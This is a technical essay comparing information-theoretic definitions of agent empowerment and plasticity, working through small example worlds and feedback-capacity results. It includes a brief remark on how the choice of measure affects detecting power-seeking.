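Empowerment is the largest value of this quantity over a set of agents. Plasticity is the same quantity with actions and observations exchanged, maximised over a set of environments. Abel and colleagues treat agent and environment as the same kind of object, a rule that turns a history into the next symbol, so an agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In their example of two poker players, Alice and Bob, each player is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

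The symmetry also gives plasticity the thermostat problem in reverse. Abel and colleagues point out that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, even an agent that watches closely and adjusts everything it does. The agent's actions fully determine its observations, so the observations carry no new information. A student who learns a great deal from a fixed textbook would score zero, which is odd for a measure of the ability to learn. Instead, Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how observations affect the agent's memory or beliefs.

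An agent needs some information from its surroundings to get anything done. Tiomkin and Tishby calculated how much it needs to reach a target in a maze of 625 cells. The agent went through a narrow door when reward was weighted more heavily relative to the amount of information used, and took a longer route when reward was weighted less. On the route through the door, it needed the most information at the entrance.

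In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) look for the policy that *maximizes* the information flowing from states to actions. Their recursion has the same one-step term as Tiomkin and Tishby's, with a discount factor that keeps the total finite. They prove that a deterministic policy can always attain the maximum. Empowerment is different, because an agent can send information through its actions only if it has some freedom to vary them.

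Lucas and Precup tested the equation in a small world with two states and two actions. In one state, the actions make no difference. In the other, each action leads with certainty to a different state, which gives one bit of empowerment over one step. The policy that maximises plasticity had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of what they call empowerment. That zero measures realised influence, the information the agent sends under this policy, and it is zero because the policy is deterministic. The agent's capacity is unaffected. In a larger world with a noisy room and a predictable one, an agent with the same objective went into the noisy room, where its moves had no effect but there was always something new to react to.

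### The limit on influencing and being influenced

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same windows cannot both be at their maximum. By the conservation law, the two add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which can't exceed the entropy of either. With two possible observations per step, empowerment and plasticity can total at most one bit per step.

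The printed bound uses b − a as the number of steps in a window from step a to step b, but a window that includes both ends has b − a + 1 steps. Adding one to each length corrects the bound. For example, an agent that freely sets a light on or off at each of three steps has 3 bits of influence, but the printed bound allows only 2. For a single step, the printed bound would be zero.

Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the lever does nothing and a coin decides whether the light is on. At the other end the mouse has full control, and the rooms in between change gradually from one extreme to the other. It is easy to put numbers on a simplified version with five rooms, in which the lever has two positions and the light either follows it or obeys a fair coin. One mouse sets the lever at random and another always sets it to match the light:

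| How often the lever decides | Influence of the random mouse on the light (bits per step) | Influence of the light on the copying mouse (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.046 | 0.954 |
| 50% | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| 75% | 0.456 | 0.544 |
| Always | 1 | 0 |

The copying mouse in the last room never changes the light or sees it change, so neither influences the other. Low plasticity therefore doesn't guarantee high influence.

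The example illustrates a practical worry that control can get in the way of learning. Abel and colleagues imagine that the coin gradually becomes biased. A mouse that stays where its lever always works will never find out, because the light it sees there depends only on its own choices.

But the theorem concerns a particular agent in a particular environment, so it limits the influence the agent exercises, not the power it holds. A mouse that can walk the length of the corridor can spend its time controlling lights or watching them, and it has both abilities before it chooses. An agent that responds readily to people may therefore still have considerable power over them, and making an agent more responsive doesn't necessarily take away its power.

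### Whether the definition contains the original one

Abel and colleagues' definition does not always reduce to the 2005 measure when the agent is open-loop, although they state that it does.

They correctly write the 2005 measure as the most information that n actions can carry about Oₙ, the single observation after the last action. Their own measure, with both windows running from 1 to n, covers all the observations from O₁ to Oₙ. When the agent is open-loop, its observations don't affect its actions, so directed information does reduce to mutual information between the actions and the whole sequence of observations. But the proof then equates this with the information about Oₙ alone.

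An agent that sets the light switch freely for three steps can produce eight different on-off sequences, so the whole sequence carries 3 bits. The 2005 measure uses only the final state, which is either on or off, so it gives 1 bit.

Narrowing the observation window to the last step gives the right answer for the switch but not in general, because the definition with windows takes the earlier observations as known. On the endless grid, once the agent's position after one step is known, only five cells remain possible after two, so the result is 2.32 bits, whereas the 2005 measure gives 3.70. The two definitions agree for a single step. Treating the whole plan as one action with one observation at the end makes them agree over longer horizons too, but then the agent can't react along the way.

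The conservation law and the mirror relationship between plasticity and empowerment do not depend on the faulty step. But the claim that directed-information empowerment is the original measure with feedback added is wrong, because the new measure also changes the output from where the agent ends up to everything that happens along the way. A higher score may come from that change alone.

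## Closed-loop empowerment over the final state: choosing policies and process empowerment

To find out what feedback adds on its own, we have to keep the output used in 2005, which was only the final state. As late as 2013, Salge and colleagues noted that most empowerment calculations had been open-loop only. Two definitions now allow feedback while keeping the final state as the output. Later papers sometimes treat them as the same, although one of them can assign 1 bit of empowerment to an agent that has no influence.

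### Choosing a policy instead of a plan

Suppose a fair coin turns a light on or off in the first minute. In the second minute, an agent that can see the light may press a button that reverses it. A plan fixed in advance is either "press" or "don't press". The light ends up on half the time with either plan, so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. But if the agent presses only when the light is off, the light always ends up on, and if it presses only when the light is on, the light always ends up off. The agent can therefore determine the final state by choosing between these two rules, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

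*Policy-choice empowerment* is the general form of this calculation:

E(s₀) = max I(F ; S_T | s₀), over all choices of p(f)

Here F is a complete feedback policy and S_T is the state after T actions. Each policy counts as one input symbol, as each action sequence did in the open-loop measure.

Tatikonda and Mitter call these policies code-functions. They trace the idea to Shannon's work on transmitters with extra information, where he called them strategies. The channel no longer has feedback when its inputs are code-functions, because each input symbol already specifies all the reactions.

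The number of code-functions is enormous, but Tatikonda and Mitter avoid searching through them by showing that only the resulting action probabilities matter. This is why directed information is convenient. The shortcut requires a receiver who sees every output, so it fails when the receiver sees only the final state.

The light with the button shows why. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose a rule. The first chooses between "press if on" and "press if off", and the second between "always press" and "never press". Both agents press half the time whether the light is on or off, so their action probabilities are identical. An observer who sees the light in both minutes can work out which rule either agent chose, but one who sees only the final state learns 1 bit about the first agent's choice and nothing about the second's.

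Computing policy-choice empowerment exactly means searching over policies. On a windy grid with five actions, a policy for two steps must specify a first action and then an action for each of the five cells where the agent might be. That makes 15,625 policies, compared with 25 action sequences. For three steps, there are about 19 trillion policies and 125 sequences.

### Options that the agent can learn

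In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a policy that also decides when to stop. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) measures empowerment as the mutual information between the choice of option and the state in which the option ends. This is policy-choice empowerment without a fixed horizon.

They give the example of an agent with three options, one of which always leads to one state while the other two always lead to a second. The agent can bring about only two different outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In general, empowerment is high when the options lead reliably to many different states.

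Gregor and colleagues are interested in the options an agent can actually carry out, since a possibility is no use to an agent that can't learn how to exploit it. Their algorithms learn a set of options and use it to estimate a lower bound on empowerment. This seems reasonable for an agent looking for things to do, but someone assessing the power of a system that learns quickly may want to know what it could do after another month of learning. Gregor and colleagues similarly say that an agent that wants empowerment should head for states where it expects to have the most control *after* learning.

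Their main argument for feedback uses a "dangerous" grid world, in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square. The square's cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right moves are safe, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Even a safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it was, so an agent that can't see its position soon loses track of which colour it is on and makes a wrong move.

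Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment for horizons of one to six steps. It was low inside the square, and it *fell* as the horizon grew, because a longer blind plan is more likely to go wrong. An agent that climbed this measure would stay in the corridor. With feedback, the agent learned options that took it safely to different parts of the square. (They write that closed-loop empowerment grows quadratically with the length of the option. It is the number of reachable cells that can grow this way, and empowerment is its logarithm.)

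They also trained agents with and without feedback on ordinary grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The table converts empowerment into an approximate number of states that the agent could reach reliably:

| World | Steps | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
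| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Doubling the number of steps in the open grid hardly helps the agent without feedback, because it becomes less certain of its position as it moves. Noise still limits the agent with feedback. In the largest of these worlds, an agent with the same number of steps but no random pushes could reach about 403 states.

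Gregor and colleagues conclude that one should not use open-loop policies even to measure empowerment. That is right for measuring what an agent with working senses could do. But an agent that must commit to its actions in advance, such as someone posting a letter of instructions, has only open-loop empowerment.

### Process empowerment

The second definition also lets the agent react, but it doesn't treat the policy as the input. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, wanted an exact value that they could compute, rather than the bounds and estimates that come from learning options. They define process empowerment as

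E(s₀) = max I(S_T₊₁ ; S₁, …, S_T, A₀, …, A_T | s₀), over all feedback policies

The first action is now A₀ and the final state is S_T₊₁. The input is all the actions *and* all the states the agent passes through on the way.

When the agent can see the whole state of a Markov decision process, the formula becomes much simpler. Only the last state and the last action affect the probabilities of the final state, so the information is

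H(S_T₊₁ | s₀) − H(S_T₊₁ | S_T, A_T)

The first term is the overall uncertainty about where the agent will end up. The second is the randomness of the last step. The formula subtracts nothing for randomness in earlier steps.

Tiomkin and colleagues find the maximum by extending the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. They build on *Extension of the Blahut–Arimoto Algorithm for Maximizing Directed Information* (Naiss and Permuter, 2013), which gives upper and lower bounds that converge to the true maximum for channels with delayed feedback. Their version, the alternating Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works as follows.

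1. Start with a random policy for each step, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of states and actions.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate, for each final state, how likely each complete history is to have led there.
3. For each history so far and each action that could come next, calculate a future term and a past term. Set the action's new probability proportional to exp(future term + past term).
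4. Repeat the last two steps until the probabilities stop changing.

The future term is the information that the rest of the run will carry about the final state, given what has happened so far and the action being considered. The past term measures how well someone who knew only the final state could reconstruct the run up to and including that action. It is the average logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, and it is closest to zero when the final state leaves little doubt about how the agent got there. An action scores well if it leaves the agent with good control later and its own effect will still be visible at the end.

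With only one action to take there is no future term, and the algorithm reduces to the original one.

Tiomkin and colleagues warn that the calculation takes more computation than the open-loop one, although the policies for different steps can be computed in parallel. But in a fully observable Markov world, the calculation doesn't need to track whole histories. The simplified formula depends only on the joint probabilities of the second-to-last state, the last action and the final state, and a policy that uses only the current state and the time can produce any joint probabilities that a more complicated policy can. The size of the problem then grows in proportion to the horizon.

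### A bridge, a hallway and a racetrack

Tiomkin and colleagues compared process empowerment with the open-loop version in three small grid worlds that they designed to highlight the difference. In these tests, the agent chooses its actions by greedy climbing.

In *Windy Bridge*, a three-cell bridge connects a narrow strip on the left to a large open area on the right. Water lies on both sides of the bridge, and an agent that falls in can no longer act. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability α, the noise level, the wind moves it to a random neighbouring cell instead.

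Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge, because many of the blind plans that start there end in the water, and then rises again. An agent that always moves to increase it will stay on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, so an agent that always moves to increase it will cross. At a noise level of 0.3, process empowerment averages 2.49 nats over all grid states. This is about 3.59 bits, equivalent to a free choice between about 12 outcomes.

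Without wind, the two measures agree exactly, because the actions determine every state and the agent has nothing to react to. As the wind increases, both averages fall, but the open-loop average falls faster.

*Hallway* and *Race* test whether empowerment can help a controller designed for an easier problem work on a harder one. In the harder problem, the state includes velocity as well as position, and the agent's actions change only the velocity. At each step, noise moves the agent to one of the eight surrounding cells with probability α. Otherwise, the agent takes the empowerment-climbing action with probability ζ and the old controller's action with probability 1 − ζ.

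The old controller in *Hallway* pushes the agent to the right, which worked until a horseshoe-shaped obstacle was added. Without noise, an agent that follows only this controller gets stuck a third of the time. Adding either open-loop or process empowerment, with a horizon of T = 3, guides it around the obstacle. At noise levels of 0.2 and above, only process empowerment still does.

In *Race*, a faulty controller usually pushes the agent around a circular track, but in a few states it pushes the agent off, which is fatal. Process empowerment kept the agent on course both without noise and at a noise level of 0.25, where open-loop empowerment almost completely failed. Tiomkin and colleagues call the effect "empowerment cushioning", because the agent keeps enough room to manoeuvre around the controller's path to recover from a bad push.

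The results are encouraging, but they are example paths and average empowerment values in worlds of a few dozen cells, not success rates across many different tasks. The only comparison is between process empowerment and the open-loop measure. Comparing process empowerment with policy-choice empowerment would have been more informative, because the two measures count different things as influence.

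### A spectator with one bit of empowerment

Suppose a fair coin toss turns a light on or off, and the light then stays that way. A spectator watches the light and can wave, shout or do nothing, but none of these actions affects it. So S₁ is the result of the coin toss, S₂ is a copy of S₁, and the spectator's actions A₀ and A₁ affect neither.

Putting this into the definition of process empowerment gives

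I(S₂ ; S₁, A₀, A₁ | s₀) = H(S₂) − H(S₂ | S₁, A₀, A₁) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The result is the same for every policy, so the maximum is also 1 bit. Open-loop empowerment, policy-choice empowerment and directed-information empowerment are all zero. The spectator does not influence the light, but seeing it in the first minute makes it possible to predict the light in the second, and process empowerment includes this predictability. A spectator who kept both eyes shut until the end would have 0 bits. (The example also shows that the maximising policy needn't be unique, although Tiomkin and colleagues describe their algorithm's solution as unique.)

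The soda-can robot gives a less artificial example. Suppose it starts with a high battery and takes two steps. To finish with a low battery, its best policy is to search, then wait if the battery is low or search again if it is still high, which works three times in four. To finish with a high battery, it can wait twice, which always works. Choosing between these policies in the best proportions gives policy-choice empowerment of 0.558 bits, compared with 0.322 bits for open-loop empowerment. Process empowerment is 1 bit, and the robot can reach this maximum by following a single fixed plan, search then wait, with no feedback and no choice. The search leaves the battery high or low with equal probability, and the wait preserves the result.

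Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity includes the influence of the observed states as well as that of the actions, and that this brings in "process noise", the randomness that arises as the policy interacts with the environment. To isolate the effect of the actions, they suggest removing the intermediate states from the logarithm while still letting the policy react to them. They didn't use this version because it has no ready-made algorithm of the Blahut–Arimoto type, and they leave finding one to future work.

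The alternative probably would not solve the problem. Removing the intermediate states from the logarithm leaves the mutual information between the actions and the final state, where the actions may depend on what the agent has seen. A spectator who raises a hand when the light is on and lowers it when the light is off then scores 1 bit again. The actions match the final state because they copy the light, which is the problem that directed information was meant to solve.

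The alternative also underestimates the empowerment of an agent with real control. In the earlier example, the light starts at random and the button reverses it. The agent can produce either final state with certainty, so its policy-choice empowerment is 1 bit. But it must press the button in some cases and not in others, so the final state can't be inferred from the presses alone. Even under the policy that makes the actions most informative about the final state, they provide only about 0.12 bits. Treating the whole policy as the input avoids both errors but requires a much larger search.

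Tiomkin and colleagues attribute the growing gap between the two measures in the bridge experiment to the agent's ability to compensate for the wind. Some of it surely is, since a policy that reacts can steer away from the water. But process empowerment also counts earlier gusts of wind as influence. At a noise level of 0.3, each step in the open area has 1.13 bits of randomness, and the formula subtracts this amount only once, for the last step, however long the run is. A blind plan loses information to the wind at every step. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each effect.

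This may not matter much when an agent uses process empowerment only to decide where to go, since the agent still crossed the bridge and got past the horseshoe. But it matters a great deal for measuring power, especially when the randomness comes from other people. Suppose a committee is equally likely to approve or reject a new road, and a resident who can't influence the decision reads about it in the newspaper and later sees the result. The resident has 1 bit of process empowerment over the road. Someone who had lost all influence over public life could therefore keep a high score just by following the news. Tiomkin and colleagues expect process empowerment to be particularly useful where several agents interact, but this error could also be largest there.

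### Separating the agent's part from the environment's

The information in a run can be divided according to where it came from. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, does this for the second of Gregor and colleagues' two algorithms, which treats the agent's whole trajectory of states and actions as the option. Kwon writes the information about the final state as a sum of two parts:

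- for each action, the average of log [p(action | history, final state) / p(action | history)]
- for each new state, the average of log [p(new state | history, action, final state) / p(new state | history, action)]

The first part measures how much the agent's moves add to the knowledge of where it will end up, and the second measures how much the environment's moves add. In a deterministic world, the second part is zero. For the spectator, the first part is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. For the agent with the button, if it presses half the time regardless of what it sees, the first part is 1 bit and the second is 0. Process empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

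Gregor and colleagues' algorithm rewards the agent only for the first part. Kwon considers leaving out the second part a bias and corrects it. In a noisy 15-by-15 grid with 35 rooms, the original algorithm failed to reach the distant rooms, while an agent trained with one of Kwon's corrections reached all of them.

However, a trajectory includes its final state, so knowing the trajectory leaves no uncertainty about the final state. The corrected total is therefore the entropy of the final state, and Kwon estimates empowerment this way, from how evenly the final states are spread. An agent carried at random to every room would get the highest possible score. What Kwon calls a bias is thus useful for measuring influence, because it keeps the environment's randomness out of the uncorrected total. For the same reason, noise of this kind does not explain the higher numbers in the feedback column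 of Gregor and colleagues' comparison.

Researchers don't always keep these definitions apart. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-loop empowerment as the capacity of a channel from a collection of policies to outcomes. It cites both Gregor and colleagues and Tiomkin and colleagues for this description, which fits only the paper by Gregor and colleagues. Its own measure is related to policy-choice empowerment, with a learned skill as the input and the state at a random later moment as the output. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present their formula, which is directed-information empowerment over the whole sequence of states, as being in the spirit of Tiomkin and colleagues. For the spectator, the formulas from *Scaling Empowered Agents* and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues both give 0 bits, while the formula from Tiomkin and colleagues gives 1.

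## When feedback changes the measure, and when it does not

The versions of empowerment differ in two respects that are easy to confuse. An agent may have to fix its actions in advance, or it may be free to react to what it sees. And the outcome may be the final state alone, or every state along the way. Combining the two choices gives four measures:

| | Outcome is the final state | Outcome is every state along the way |
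|---|---|---|
| Actions fixed in advance | Open-loop | Interleaved |
| Actions may react | Policy-choice | Directed-information |

*Interleaved empowerment* has received little attention. Salge and colleagues mention it in a footnote and warn that it partly measures how rich the agent's action sequences are. Process empowerment doesn't fit in the table because it treats the states along the way as part of the input.

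Only a move down a column shows what feedback adds, and the step from the 2005 measure to directed-information empowerment is diagonal.

### How the versions are ordered

For an agent that sees the whole state of a Markov decision process, with the same starting state and horizon throughout,

open-loop ≤ policy-choice ≤ process

open-loop ≤ policy-choice ≤ directed-information

The proof has three steps. As before, F is the agent's choice of policy, A₁ to A_T are its actions, and S_T is the final state.

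1. *Open-loop is at most policy-choice.* A fixed plan is a feedback policy that ignores everything the agent sees. The policy-choice maximum therefore covers every distribution that the open-loop maximum covers, and more, so it can't be smaller.
2. *Policy-choice is at most directed-information.* The whole sequence of states includes the final one, so I(F ; S_T) ≤ I(F ; S₁, …, S_T). Tatikonda and Mitter prove that the right-hand side equals the directed information from the actions to the states. That can't exceed the largest directed information any policy could generate.
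3. *Policy-choice is at most process.* Adding variables to the input never lowers the information, so I(F ; S_T) ≤ I(F, S₁, …, S_T₋₁, A₁, …, A_T ; S_T). But F is redundant on the right, because the last state and the last action already fix the probabilities of the final state. Without F, what remains is the quantity that process empowerment maximises. (An agent that picks a policy at random and follows it behaves like an agent with one randomised feedback policy, so the maximum does cover this case.)

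Process empowerment can be smaller or larger than directed-information empowerment. Someone who can set a light freely for two minutes has 1 bit of process empowerment and 2 bits of directed-information empowerment, while the spectator who can only watch a light has 1 bit and 0 bits. Process empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of final states, no matter how many steps the agent takes, whereas the limit on directed-information empowerment is the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions.

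Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the directed-information form is at least as large as the open-loop and final-state forms, so they use it as the most generous measure of available influence. Their argument holds if the final-state form is policy-choice empowerment but fails if it is process empowerment, as the spectator example shows.

### Four two-step worlds

Four small worlds show most of the ways the measures can differ. The agent acts twice in each world, and the values are in bits.

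| World | Open-loop | Policy-choice | Process | Directed-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free switch: the light always follows the switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noisy switch: at each step, the light does the opposite with probability 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.062 |
| Reversible controls: before the last action, the controls visibly reverse with probability 0.1 | 0.531 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectator: the light is random and the agent can only watch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

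Reacting is useless in the first two worlds because the second setting of the switch determines where the light ends up, and the switch works equally well (or badly) whatever happened before. Directed-information empowerment is twice as high only because it includes the light's position after the first step.

In the third world, the agent's first action has no effect. During that step, the switch's wiring reverses with probability 0.1, and a warning lamp comes on if it does. The agent then moves the switch up or down. With normal wiring, up turns the light on and down turns it off; reversed wiring swaps these effects. The warning lamp then goes out, so the final state is just "on" or "off".

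For *open-loop* empowerment, the agent must choose up or down before it can see the lamp. Whichever it chooses, the light responds as expected nine times in ten. This is a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 0.1, so the capacity is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

For *policy-choice* empowerment, the agent can choose between two rules. "Up if the lamp is off, down if it is on" always turns the light on, and the opposite rule always turns it off. An agent that picks each rule half the time has H(S₂) = 1 and H(S₂ | F) = 0, which gives 1 bit. No measure of information about the final state can exceed 1 bit, because there are only two final states.

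*Process* empowerment is the largest value of H(S₂) − H(S₂ | S₁, A₂). The wiring and the switch position together determine the light, so the second term is zero. The first term is 1 bit if the agent moves the switch up half the time, so the empowerment is 1 bit.

*Directed information* has one term for each step. The first is I(A₁ ; S₁), which is zero because the agent can't affect the wiring. The second is I(A₁, A₂ ; S₂ | S₁) = H(S₂ | S₁) − H(S₂ | S₁, A₂). Under either wiring, an agent that moves the switch up half the time makes the light equally likely to be on or off, so the second term is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

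The last three values are the same, but for different reasons. The agent must look at the lamp to get 1 bit of policy-choice empowerment, but it can get 1 bit of directed information by tossing a coin and never looking. This is because the *observer* sees the lamp and can work out from the light which way the switch went. Interleaved empowerment is therefore also 1 bit here. It equals directed-information empowerment in all four worlds, so none of the differences between the first and last columns comes from letting the agent react.

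The result also depends on the warning lamp going out. If it stayed on, the final state would record both the light and the reversal. An observer could then decode a blind choice of up or down, and open-loop empowerment would rise from 0.531 bits to 1 bit, the same as policy-choice empowerment. The apparent benefit of feedback would disappear, although the agent could do the same things as before. Process empowerment would rise to 1.469 bits, because it would include the 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the wiring as part of the agent's influence.

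### A move that is both a loss and a gain

Feedback can reverse the order of situations' scores as well as raise them. If it only raised every score by a similar amount, the choice of measure would matter less, because we could still compare situations.

Imagine the third world with the controls reversing half the time instead of one time in ten. A blind choice of up or down now has no effect on the chance that the light ends up on, so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that looks at the lamp can still produce either result with certainty, so policy-choice empowerment is still 1 bit. (In general, if the controls reverse with probability r, looking at the lamp is worth H(r) bits, which is the whole of the uncertainty about the wiring.)

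Suppose an agent can leave the noisy switch, which scores 0.531 bits on both measures, for a room with these controls. If it does, its open-loop empowerment falls by 0.531 bits and its policy-choice empowerment rises by 0.469. Process empowerment also rises, from 0.531 to 1. Directed-information empowerment falls slightly, from 1.062 to 1, because the switch works in both steps and the room's controls work only in the second. The move is therefore a loss of power on two measures and a gain on the other two.

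It is hard to call the move a loss for an agent that can see the lamp and respond in time, because it gets the result it wants every time in the room and only nine times in ten at the switch. But for a company that has to submit a sealed bid before it knows the auction's rules, the room is the better comparison for what it has lost, and the open-loop score is the right measure. The choice of measure depends on things like how fast the agent can react and what it can see while acting.

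The choice of measure affects any attempt to detect power-seeking by checking whether an agent moves towards states with higher empowerment. A step from the switch to the room would count as evidence for power-seeking under policy-choice empowerment, but as evidence against it under open-loop empowerment. An agent that acted to increase its open-loop empowerment would stay at the switch, while one that acted to increase its policy-choice empowerment would go to the room.

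### Worlds in which reacting adds nothing

Feedback can't raise a final-state measure if, once all the agent's actions are known, the earlier states give no further information about the final state. In that case, the choice of policy can affect the final state only through the actions it produces, so I(F ; S_T) is at most I(A₁, …, A_T ; S_T). The agent could have chosen the same action sequences with the same probabilities without observing the states, so open-loop and policy-choice empowerment are equal. By a similar argument, process empowerment is equal to both.

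Deterministic worlds meet this condition because the actions determine every state. If an agent's policy is to turn left on seeing a wall, and a wall is already certain to be there, the policy is the same as a plan that includes a left turn. All three final-state measures are therefore equal.

The noisy switch also meets the condition, since the light's last position depends only on the last action and fresh noise. With a horizon of one step, all the measures agree in any world, because the agent has no intermediate state to react to and the sequence contains only the final state.

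For measures that use the whole sequence, the classic result is Shannon's theorem that feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a *memoryless* channel, one in which each output depends only on the current input. *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956) proved this for a sender who learns exactly what the receiver got before choosing each new symbol. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback* gives a short modern proof. Let M be the message, Xₜ the symbol sent at time t and Yₜ the symbol received.

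1. The information that the outputs carry about the message is the sum, over all uses of the channel, of I(M ; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁).
2. Each term is at most I(M, Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁ ; Yₜ), because counting the past outputs as part of the input can only add information.
3. The message and the past outputs affect Yₜ only by determining what the sender transmits, so this is at most I(Xₜ ; Yₜ), which is at most the capacity C.

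The total after T uses is therefore at most T × C, which is also the capacity of T uses without feedback. For example, two uses of the noisy switch carry at most 2 × 0.531 = 1.062 bits, whether or not the agent looks at the light in between.

Few interesting environments are memoryless, since moving, building or breaking something usually affects what the agent can do next. But Shannon adds that his result extends to channels with memory if the sender can calculate the channel's internal state from the initial state and the symbols it has sent. For example, suppose an agent moves between rooms along a corridor, and its moves always succeed. Each room has a switch and a light that responds to it with some noise. The noise level differs between rooms, and the noise is independent each time the switch is used. The agent can work out which room it is in from where it started and the moves it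 has made. Seeing the lights adds nothing to its directed-information empowerment, because its best policy depends only on its position and the number of steps left.

### Memory and second chances

Feedback may help when the sender can't calculate the channel's state. *To Feed or Not to Feed Back* (Asnani, Permuter and Weissman, 2010) gives the example of the trapdoor channel, which David Blackwell introduced in 1961. A box holds a ball marked 0 or 1. The sender drops in another marked ball, and one of the two falls out at random to the receiver. The ball left behind affects what can come out next time. A sender who sees which ball fell out knows which one is still in the box, but without that feedback soon loses track. The capacity is strictly higher with feedback. By 2010, researchers had calculated the capacity with feedback exactly, but the capacity without it was still an open problem.

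A small world with three buttons shows the same effect for an agent. A coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms, each with a light. In the first room, button A turns the light on, B turns it off and C sets it on or off at random. In the second room, A and C swap roles. An agent that sees which room it is in can avoid the useless button and has 1 bit of directed-information empowerment. An agent that can't see the room does best by pressing A and C about 26% of the time each and B the rest of the time, which gives 0.705 bits. The observer sees the room in both cases, so the difference here comes from feedback.

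For final-state measures, memory in the environment often gives the agent a second chance. Suppose the noisy switch now leaves the light as it is unless the agent tries to change it. The light is off at first, the agent has two steps, and an attempt to turn the light on works nine times in ten. Without feedback, the agent can keep the light off with certainty, but no plan turns it on more than 90% of the time. A blind second attempt doesn't help, because it leaves the light off one time in ten whether or not the first attempt worked. With feedback, the agent tries again only if the first attempt failed, so it can get the light on 99% of the time. Empowerment rises from 0.763 bits to 0.960. Each attempt is as noisy as before, but feedback now helps because the agent can leave a good result alone.

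For some communication channels, the gain from feedback is strictly limited. One example is a channel with *coloured* Gaussian noise, whose successive values are correlated, giving the channel memory. *The Capacity of the Gaussian Channel with Feedback* (1970) proves that feedback can at most double the capacity of such a channel when the sender's average power is limited. The gain disappears as the correlations disappear. Asnani and colleagues cite a later result by Cover and Pombra that limits the gain to half a bit per use.

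No such limit applies to final-state empowerment. If an agent controls a dial with 1,024 positions, and sees the world shift the dial's numbering by a random amount before turning it, open-loop empowerment is 0 bits and policy-choice empowerment is 10 bits. Adding more positions can make the gap arbitrarily large.

### What researchers expected in 2013

In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make "little qualitative and quantitative difference for most scenarios" while making the calculations much harder. They were right about the calculations, and also about many of the worlds researchers had studied by then, since the grid, the pushable box and the maze are all deterministic.

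Despite its name, open-loop empowerment has the advantage that an agent can still use feedback while trying to increase it. The agent observes its new state after every step, and only the calculation assumes fixed plans. In the world with reversible controls, an agent that recalculated once the lamp was visible would find that it had 1 bit of open-loop empowerment, whichever way the controls were wired.

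Salge and Polani, two of the three researchers who made the 2013 prediction, also worked on the 2025 paper that introduced process empowerment. In that paper, Tiomkin and colleagues call the worlds in earlier studies "forgiving" because open-loop empowerment got worse only gradually as noise increased. The prediction fails in worlds like their windy bridge, where one uncorrected gust can be fatal and a better region lies on the other side. Looking again after each step doesn't help much there, because the agent has to see the value of crossing before it sets out.

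Their numbers overstate the gain, since process empowerment also counts some of the wind as influence. Gregor and colleagues' 2016 comparison is better evidence, but it relies on learned estimates. In their largest world with four rooms, feedback added about 3.3 bits, although the grid had no deadly water. The 2013 prediction seems to have been wrong for most worlds in which random disturbances build up and the agent can correct them.

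### One attempt or many

All of these values are channel capacities, which Shannon defines using long codes and many uses of the same channel. For an agent, one use is a complete run from a given starting state. Transmitting at capacity would require returning the agent to that state repeatedly, which is impossible once it has fallen off the bridge. An observer would also have to decode the long record of results.

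Separate runs from the same state form a memoryless channel, so Shannon's theorem applies to them too. Letting the agent see how its earlier runs turned out would not raise its capacity per run, even though feedback *within* a run might.

It can take many uses of a channel to get close to its capacity. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 0.11 and a capacity of about 0.5 bits. Without feedback, a code needs about 3,000 uses to reach 90% of that capacity. With feedback and the freedom to stop as soon as the message has got through, 200 uses are enough on average. Most of the benefit comes from being able to stop early, since feedback hardly speeds things up for channels of this kind when the number of uses is fixed.

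So feedback can be very useful even when it leaves the capacity unchanged. This is even clearer in the main subject of Shannon's paper, the *zero-error capacity*, the highest rate at which a sender can transmit with no chance of a mistake. One of his examples is equivalent to a panel with four buttons. The first lights a red or yellow lamp at random, the second yellow or blue, and the third blue or red. The fourth always lights a white lamp. Any two of the first three buttons can light the same lamp, so without feedback a sender who can't risk a mistake is limited to 1 bit per press. With feedback, the limit is 1.32 bits. When the yellow lamp comes on, the receiver knows that the sender pressed the first or second button, and the sender, who also sees the lamp, can use later presses to show which it was. The ordinary capacity of the panel is the same with and without feedback.

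None of this is a problem in a deterministic world. There, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, capacity measures how many outcomes can be told apart without error, so an agent with 3 bits can pick any one of eight outcomes and get it on the first attempt.

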